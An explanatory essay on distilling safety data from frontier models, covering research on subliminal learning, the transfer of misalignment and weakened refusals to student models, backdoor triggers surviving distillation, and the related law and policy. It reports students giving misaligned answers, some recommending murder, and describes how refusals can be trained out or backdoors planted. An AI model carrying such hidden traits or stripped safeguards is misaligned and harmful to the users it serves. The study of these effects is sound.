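### How much capability safety data could carry

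Anthropic says that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous capabilities, including in biology and hacking, even when it is trained on exchanges that contain little about those subjects.

Safety datasets vary widely in how much they could teach a student model, and the table ranks the common kinds from least to most. Only the last row is based on measurements, which covered coding and science. The other rows are inferences, because there seems to be no published test of how much general ability a student gains from labels or refusals alone.

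| Kind of data | Likely capability gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm labels and scores | Almost none (inference) | A choice among ten categories holds at most $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits, so 10,000 labels hold about 4 kilobytes. |
| Short refusals | Almost none (inference) | They repeat a few sentences and contain no problem-solving. |
| Preference ratings | Little (inference) | Ratings of tone or harm teach taste. Ratings of difficult code could teach more. |
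| Nuanced safe answers and critiques | Some (inference) | They contain facts and arguments, though the 2023 students mostly learned style from comparable text. |
| Transcripts of successful attacks | Depends on the content (inference) | The answers may themselves contain dangerous instructions. |
| Long reasoning traces | Most (measured elsewhere) | Anthropic's student did better on a coding test with full traces than with summaries. |

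A student model probably learns little about coding from even a long trace about whether to answer a question on lock-picking. A provider worried about others copying its model's capabilities therefore has much less reason to object to 10,000 refusals than to 10,000 traces from a mixed set of hard problems.

### Subliminal learning

Data can carry almost no capability and still change how a student behaves. Cloud, Le and colleagues tested this effect, called subliminal learning, in several ways in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026).

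1. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) telling it that it loved owls.
2. They asked this teacher to continue sequences of numbers and collected 30,000 continuations.
3. A program threw out every continuation that was not in the right numerical format. Across the teachers they tried, this removed 23% to 38%. They then kept 10,000 at random.
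4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on those numbers, without the owl instruction.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The model named the owl 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher with no instruction, or from one told to love another animal, had no such effect.

A more worrying trait, misalignment, passed to the student in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, and had it write number sequences. They removed 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Another copy of GPT-4.1, trained on the remaining numbers, gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions like "hey I feel bored". The original model gave none, and students of aligned teachers gave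 under 1%.

They then replaced the numbers with worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They discarded every solution with a wrong answer and every solution that GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, found at all suspect, which removed 56% of the bad teacher's solutions. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder.

Cloud and colleagues have good evidence that the traits did not come from faint references to owls or violence that the filters had missed. When they put the number sequences into a model's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, the model's preferences did not change. The effect also mostly vanished when teacher and student had different base models (the models before the trait was added), although any model should have been able to read a hidden reference. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably influence Qwen2.5-7B,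 or vice versa. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, but according to an OpenAI developer they began from the same initial parameters.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same parameters and that a small change $\Delta_T$ gives the teacher its trait. Let $J$ describe how the outputs on some set of prompts respond to changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its own change is

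$$\Delta_S \propto J^\top J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T \propto \lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Whatever the prompts are about, the student's step can't point away from the teacher's, and it almost always points partly towards it. If the two models start from different parameters, $\Delta_T$ is no longer the difference between them and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for a single small step in which the student imitates the teacher's outputs, so it only partly explains the results of the long experiments with sampled text.

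### Replications and limits

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, could not repeat the GPT-4.1 experiments because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service those experiments relied on. Using open-weight models, they confirmed subliminal learning in Qwen2.5-7B, but the effect was weaker in Gemma-3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B.

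In the most dramatic result, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher told to favour Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. Qwen also declined questions about politicians less often after such training. The effect was reversed for some animals, with students naming the elephant, dog and tiger less often than before. Training on chess moves also passed on preferences, though less strongly than training on numbers.

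Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The rank of a LoRA fine-tune sets the size of the matrices it adds. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect shrank above or below the best rank, and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained with Qwen's default prompt, named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and in 12.9% without it. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

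Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA may go too far, because Cloud and colleagues also found it in a small image classifier that did not use LoRA. The classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits by matching its teacher's extra outputs on random images, provided both models started with the same weights. The criticism is serious for language models, but the effect is still relevant to open safety data because many academic groups fine-tune with LoRA.

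Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied how the signal builds up. They scored each training example by how much more likely it was under the teacher's biased prompt than under neutral ones. The score barely predicted a single example's effect on the student at the start of training (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). But these small effects added up, and after 200 training steps on groups of examples with similar scores, the score's correlation with the student's drift was 0.77 to 0.85.

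Liu and colleagues also found much weaker transfer between different models. Their defence penalises the student during training whenever it drifts too far in the direction of the trait. It cut misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of performance on the main task, but the trainer has to know which trait to watch for.

### How much of a teacher's flaw gets through

A slightly unsafe teacher may not make its students unsafe. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* tested this by suppressing refusal in two chat models, subtracting different amounts of the internal direction that largely controls it. The researchers had each weakened teacher answer 1,000 harmless prompts, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the answers. The table gives the percentage of 100 jailbreak prompts that got an unsafe answer.

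| Strength of suppression | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The Llama-2 student stayed safe until its teacher had lost almost all its refusals, then took on a quarter to a third of the teacher's loss of safety. The Qwen2.5 student took on more at every step. At the strongest setting, its unsafe answers rose by 54 points, compared with 88 for its teacher, a transfer ratio of 0.61.

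These teachers wrote ordinary prose, and the researchers filtered out only broken or repetitive answers. A teacher that can't refuse may write more eagerly in ways a reader could spot, so the signal was not necessarily hidden. With only 100 test prompts per model, small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

### Imprinting across different models

If unintended traits passed only between models that share a base model, most people who train an open-weight model on answers from Claude or GPT would be protected. Tang and Yen's main experiment makes that protection less certain. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, making one more willing to accept harm to people for the sake of a goal and the other more reluctant. Both versions then solved ordinary science and knowledge questions. The researchers kept only correct solutions to questions that all their versions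 of the model could solve, and used these to train students with different base models.

The students took on their teachers' attitudes, an effect Tang and Yen call imprinting. On ManagerBench, where a model must choose between its business objective and avoiding harm to people, the Qwen2.5-7B student of the reluctant teacher avoided harm in 58.7% of cases, and the student of the accepting teacher in 31.0%. For the Granite students, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%.

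Teachers made from a Mistral model had a weaker influence on their students, and almost none on Granite. Students picked up their teachers' leanings in difficult trade-offs, but their willingness to answer plainly harmful requests did not consistently follow their teachers'.

Part of the signal was in the 2% or so of words where the two teachers would have continued differently. When the researchers left those words out of the training loss, the gap between the Granite students fell from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and the gap between the Qwen students fell from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random words did not help. The words that carried the signal were ordinary ones, such as "rather" and "spread" for the accepting teacher and "hold" and "outcome" for the reluctant one. They mattered only in some of the places where they appeared, so a banned-word list would not work.

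Having another model reword the solutions did not remove the effect either, and the rewording model also influenced the student. The Qwen student's harm avoidance fell by 14.5 points when Ministral reworded the unmodified teacher's solutions and rose by 18.6 points when Granite did. The choice of rewriter had a larger effect than the original teacher's attitude had in the main experiment.

Tang and Yen then tried to correct the students with preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. All became more careful, but those taught by the accepting teacher remained less careful than those taught by the unmodified one. The gap narrowed from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data instead lowered harm avoidance to below 8% in every student, and each complied with at least 60% of the requests in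 a standard test of harmful prompts.

This does not contradict the *Nature* study, because any model can learn from the choices of wording and emphasis in a worked solution, but numbers have no meaning that a different model could pick up. Tang and Yen also built their teachers to differ sharply in one attitude. Two commercial models might differ less, or in several attitudes at once.

### Hidden triggers

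Someone might use a backdoor to plant a behaviour in other people's models. A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor would survive distillation. They trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, then distilled them into students of the same or smaller size from the same model family. The students trained on either number sequences or answers to ordinary instructions. Some saw only the teacher's text, while others were trained to match its probabilities.

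The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts that each student refused, using the most effective trigger, a combination of common words. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of these prompts, and the untrained students refused almost none.

| Student | Text of numbers | Text of ordinary answers | Probabilities on numbers | Probabilities on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 69.0 |
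| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 56.5 |

Text alone transmitted almost none of the backdoor, because the teacher behaves normally when the trigger is missing. The teacher's probabilities reveal more, plausibly because a prompt containing one or two of the trigger words already makes a refusal slightly more likely, even if the teacher goes on to answer. Customers of frontier models mostly get text, so a published dataset is unlikely to transmit this kind of backdoor unless it includes triggered examples. An earlier study by De Muri and colleagues did transmit some specially built triggers through text, so the risk is not zero.

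Mansurov and colleagues also fine-tuned teachers on test questions, and report that the students improved on the same tests even when trained only on numbers from these teachers. On GPQA, the smallest Qwen student rose from 26.3% to 29.8%, but a student trained on numbers from a clean teacher reached 28.3%, a difference of only three questions. The gap was much larger on ARC, a test of school science, at 56.3% against 47.4%. The Gemma students gained nothing on ARC from training on numbers.

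### Filtering a dataset by reading it

Reading the rows is still worthwhile because it catches answers that comply with a harmful request, wrong labels, leaked personal data, and perhaps a strange phrase that always precedes a refusal, but it won't catch the traits described here. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.50 is guessing. Human inspection and an automated judge did no better in Cloud and colleagues' work. The signal in any one row is tiny, so there may be no bad rows to delete.

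Short labels may also carry a teacher's traits. In the Qwen replication, one-digit numbers passed on preferences more strongly than three-digit ones, and harm scores are short numbers. A score has to fit the message it grades, so the teacher has less freedom in choosing it than in generating a random sequence, but nobody seems to have tested whether this limits the transfer.

A publisher can judge the risk of passing on unintended traits better from the data's origin than from its text. If a group collected refusals from Claude as Anthropic sells it, for training Llama or Qwen models, the kind of subliminal learning in the *Nature* study is unlikely. The trained models may pick up some of Claude's general attitudes through imprinting, which some users would welcome. The risk rises if the group fine-tuned the teacher, removed its refusals or gave it a role in the system prompt. The dataset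 card should mention any of these changes and the teacher's exact version.

Open-weight teachers are the safer choice legally, but they need more care to avoid passing on unintended traits. Someone who downloads refusals written by a Qwen model may well use them to fine-tune a Qwen model, and subliminal learning works best when the teacher and student share a base model. This hardly matters if the teacher is unmodified, because the student already resembles it. If the teacher is one of the many altered versions posted online, the trainer should pick a student from another family.

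A publisher with a modest budget can also test the data directly. It can fine-tune one small model on the dataset and another on the same prompts answered by an unmodified teacher, then compare them on questions unrelated to the data. This would easily reveal differences as large as those between Tang and Yen's students, provided the publisher tests for the right behaviour.

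## Arguments for and against letting others copy safe behaviour

Short refusals and harm labels probably teach a student model almost nothing about coding or mathematics, so a provider that let others train on them would give away little of what it sells. Most debate about distillation is about copying whole models, and some of the arguments are much weaker when applied to safety data.

### The case for copying

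Safe behaviour resembles a public good. Several developers can train on the same refusal without using it up, and when a chatbot declines to explain how to send anthrax by post, most of the people it protects are not its developer's customers. A company that pays for careful safety training therefore captures only part of the benefit and will tend to spend too little. Letting others reuse the results produces more benefit from the same spending.

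The benefit of letting others copy safe behaviour depends on the type of harm. A teenager who asks about self-harm will use whichever chatbot is at hand, so each additional chatbot that answers well helps. Someone trying to make a nerve agent will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so better refusals in other models won't stop them. Copying may also work poorly, since two of the three student models trained on o1-mini's answers became less safe.

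Small developers have the most to gain from being allowed to copy safe behaviour. Interconnects suggests that most startups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree, and lists preference data as one of the usual purposes. A team that gave this up would have to pay human raters, do less safety training, or use an open-weight teacher, as Nvidia did when it trained its Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models. An open-weight teacher is probably good enough for plain refusals, but nobody seems to have measured whether it is good enough for questions that need judgement, such as one about a dangerous drug dose.

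Others worry about concentration of power. Henderson and Lemley consider it undesirable, and perhaps dangerous, for a few AI companies to hold so much power. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that safe and lawful distillation helps keep the companies with the most computing power and user data from dominating AI. An open letter in support of open-weight models, which the software developer Willison reproduces online, makes the related argument that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI later signed the letter, though its own terms forbid using its outputs to train competing models.

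The argument that copying reduces market concentration applies mainly to coding and reasoning, which challengers copy to catch up. This is the copying that providers most want to prevent. Copying refusals does not make a company a serious competitor, and it could even increase one form of concentration, because many companies would then apply a single company's judgement about what to decline.

The most common complaint is that AI companies are inconsistent. Data Leverage's January 2025 newsletter post *Live by the free-content-for-training sword* points out that they claim the right to train on almost anything while denying rivals the right to train on their own outputs. It compares a provider enforcing its terms to a lone driver in the carpool lane who tries to arrest another lone driver. Sokhansanj adds that the same companies have benefited from open-source software, published research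 and their users' conversations.

The inconsistency argument weakens the companies' claim to have been wronged, but it doesn't show that distillation is acceptable. If training on books without permission wrongs their writers, developers who train a student model on Claude's answers also profit from those books without paying the writers. The argument requires one rule for everybody, and a legislature could satisfy it by restricting both practices.

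### The case against

People who copy a model's behaviour choose what to keep and can leave out the safeguards. DeepSeek, for example, allegedly used Claude to write answers that avoid subjects the Chinese government dislikes. However, this concern applies mostly to copying capabilities. A developer who copies refusals presumably wants a model that refuses, and one who doesn't want that needs no permission to ignore them. A hostile developer could use refusal data to train a model to comply with harmful requests, by marking each refusal as the worse of two answers. The harmful prompts needed for this are already public in standard safety tests, so another dataset would add little.

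A provider also can't monitor or withdraw a copy. If Claude's advice on mixing two medicines turns out to be wrong, Anthropic can correct its own model within days, but the bad answer stays in every downloaded dataset and every student model trained on it. Anthropic says it has "no visibility into deployment" of such models, so it cannot notice misuse.

The same is true of any open-weight model, and OpenAI accepted this when it released GPT-OSS. A company that runs a student as a service can watch for misuse itself, and is better placed to do so than the teacher's provider. This doesn't help with students whose weights are public, because nobody monitors those. Henderson and Lemley would add that the terms don't solve the problem either, and may give a false sense that somebody has recourse against people who ignore them.

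The worry that one company's values and errors will spread is harder to dismiss.

 

A hundred student models trained on one teacher's outputs will tend to share its blind spots. A jailbreak that works on one may work on many, and if the teacher is too cautious about sexual health, its students will be too. Tang and Yen's student models also absorbed attitudes that were not stated in their training data. Henderson and Lemley raise a similar concern about providers' usage rules, such as a blanket ban on medical diagnosis, which does more harm once it becomes widespread.

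Developers can reduce how much a student model picks up its teacher's attitudes by mixing teachers and by having people review the answers on contested subjects. Training without a teacher wouldn't make the student neutral, since its attitudes would come from web text that already contains plenty of chatbot writing.

Finally, copying may discourage investment in safety. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes the pessimistic view of the frontier companies, in which they never cover their costs because free alternatives become "good enough". If rivals could also copy their safety work for free, these companies would have less reason to pay for it.

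This argument is strong for capabilities but weaker for safe behaviour. Few customers pay for Claude because of its refusals, and Anthropic would still need safety training to avoid lawsuits, regulatory action and scandals. The argument has some force where safety helps sell the product, as it may with hospitals and banks.

### Who answers for a student model

The company that trains a student model or builds it into a product is normally responsible for what the model does. In the United States, a person harmed by a chatbot would rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law. To hold the teacher model's provider liable, that person would have to blame it for a model that it did not build or sell and whose training it had forbidden. A provider that permitted the training could no longer say it had forbidden it, so its lawyers may be reluctant to give permission. A licence could disclaim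 the provider's liability to the developer, but not to people harmed by the developer's chatbot.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a student model for free would usually be exempt, but a company that uses the same model in a paid service would not.

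When models are trained on the outputs of earlier models in a long chain, it is hard to say which ones count as students. Interconnects asks whether a model is distilled from GPT if its training text came from a small PDF-to-text tool that was itself trained on GPT-made data. Variant expects American challengers to distil open Chinese models, as Thinking Machines did for its Inkling model. If the accusations against Chinese developers are right, some of Claude's habits could reach an American product this way. The product's maker would be responsible for that behaviour without having dealt with Anthropic.

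### Duties under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, every developer that places a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the developer to name any general-purpose models on the market that it used to generate training data. This covers distillation and AI feedback, so it includes refusals and preference ratings. It excludes the use of a model to clean or enrich data, so a developer that filters its training text with GPT's harm labels need not mention GPT.

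A company that secretly distilled Claude must therefore name Claude or publish a false summary. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since 2 August 2026 it can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before 2 August 2025.

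A developer that collects refusals from Claude must name Claude under this rule, but one that downloads the same refusals in a public dataset usually need not. Developers report public datasets in a separate part of the template and have to name only those that exceed 3% of their public data of the same type, such as text. Ten thousand refusals of 50 tokens each come to 500,000 tokens, which is 0.00005% of the data for a student trained on a trillion tokens of public text. The developer can cover these refusals with a general description, which "could" mention synthetic data.

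Most safety fine-tuning starts from an existing model, and the Act rarely applies to the person who does it. Guidelines quoted by PYMNTS make a modifier responsible as a provider only after a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one-third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, fixed thresholds apply, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the lower one as a third of $10^{23}$ operations.

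Suppose a group fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens and goes through the data three times. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(1.5\times10^{7})\approx 7\times10^{17}$$

Even the lower fixed threshold is about 46,000 times higher. The calculation is the same for someone who trains the refusals out of a model, which can change its risks considerably at very little cost. The rule therefore exempts both people who add safe behaviour and people who remove it. Separate rules may still apply to a business that uses the modified model in a product. A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and name the original model.

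### New York and California

New York almost regulated distillation directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, counted a student model as a frontier model if its developer distilled it from one and spent more than $5 million on computation, whether or not the teacher's provider had agreed. The Act's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models, so the clause would mainly have affected large companies' own smaller models. *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a critique by the law firm BurgherGray, called the clause a "trap" and noted that the state had no practical way to enforce the Act against a Chinese developer without a US presence.

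Lawmakers then dropped the clause, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. That total includes the developer's later fine-tuning but apparently not the computation used to train a separate teacher. A student model trained with $10^{25}$ operations would fall outside the law even if it nearly matched a teacher that the law covers. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends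 the RAISE Act* describes the amendments as bringing New York closer to California's SB 53. Cooley's comparison indicates that California's definition of a frontier model has no distillation clause either.

### Proposals for reform

Providers could best support open safety data, without letting others copy their models' capabilities, by publishing such data themselves and adding an exception to their terms for particular kinds of output.

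| Proposal | What would change | Who would bear the cost | Would it license capability copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-research exception in the terms | Customers could train on some outputs and publish them | Providers, which would have to deal with abuse | Not if it lists kinds of output. Probably, if it depends on the customer's purpose. |
| Openly licensed safety data from providers | Anyone could train on the data without an account | Providers, which would write and check it | No, because the provider chooses the rows |
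| Written permission on standard terms | Published conditions would replace individual requests | Providers, which would review applications, and applicants, who would wait | Only if the conditions were loose |
| Provenance records | Users could see which model wrote each row | Dataset publishers and model developers | No, because a record grants no rights |
| Statutes instead of private terms | Legislatures would ban harmful uses, and courts would not enforce competing-model clauses | Legislatures, courts and providers | Yes |

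Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts even when the law would not enforce them. Competing-model clauses therefore restrain conscientious researchers more than determined distillers, and conscientious researchers would benefit most from an exception. An exception for "safety research" would be easy to abuse, because anyone can claim that purpose. A better one would name the permitted outputs, such as harm labels, short refusals and ratings of harmfulness. It would also require an account in the customer's real name and exclude reasoning traces and answers to ordinary tasks. Nuanced answers on sensitive subjects would be harder to place, since they contain facts as well as caution. Unlike the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, such an exception would cover training. OpenAI could make a smaller change by letting customers publish the classifiers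 that it already allows them to train.

Model providers could publish safety data themselves, as Anthropic has done before. Other researchers built the QHarm test from Anthropic's data. Having a model write 10,000 refusals costs perhaps a few hundred dollars at customer prices, so most of the expense would be human checking. The provider could also give the teacher model special instructions for the task, as the RealSafe team did, instead of publishing its chatbot's ordinary answers. The licence would have to state that it overrides the provider's terms of service, or those terms would still bind the provider's customers. The main drawback is that the provider would choose the subjects and the tone, so its values would spread further.

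Anthropic's terms already provide for written permission. This would be more useful to outsiders if the company published its conditions, set a deadline for answering and promised not to consider whether the research might embarrass it. According to CNAS, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lets users restrict their requests to models whose authors permit distillation. A provider could mark permission in a similar way for each kind of output. CNAS notes that OpenRouter's filter depends on voluntary compliance and won't constrain a determined adversary, but marking permission would still help people who want to follow the rules.

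If a provider announced that one version of its model had given wrong advice about medicines, developers with good provenance records could find and delete the affected rows. But a publisher who names Claude as the source of its training answers may be documenting its own breach of contract. Records will probably stay patchy unless providers offer an exception to their terms or a standard permission. The EU could help by requiring developers to name the model that produced any public dataset of model outputs, whatever its size.

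Henderson and Lemley prefer legislation because it goes through a political process, whereas companies impose their terms unilaterally. They also expect companies to enforce bans on competition long before bans on harmful use. They criticise California's AI Transparency Act for relying on private terms. The Act makes AI companies use their licences to require licensees to preserve hidden labels on AI-generated content, but courts might not enforce such licences. They concede that regulation can be unreasonable too, and that private terms can restrict some hateful speech that the First Amendment might stop legislators from restricting.

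Henderson and Lemley's approach would allow a university to fine-tune a chatbot on Claude's refusals, but it would also allow a company to copy Claude's coding ability through a properly registered account. They accept this because they value competition, but someone who thinks that rapid copying of dangerous capabilities is the greater risk would not accept it.

Sokhansanj proposes a narrower approach, in which governments would act against false accounts and ban evasion but would not create new property-like rights in outputs. He also wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them, and to consider stronger measures only if it finds a real safety risk. Toner similarly favours sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, and warns that some measures against distillation could make American companies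 less competitive.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports advocates' warning that treating distillation as theft of intellectual property could lead to restrictions on open-weight models, including ones their developers built independently. Safety researchers would then lose the teacher models they can currently use without asking permission.
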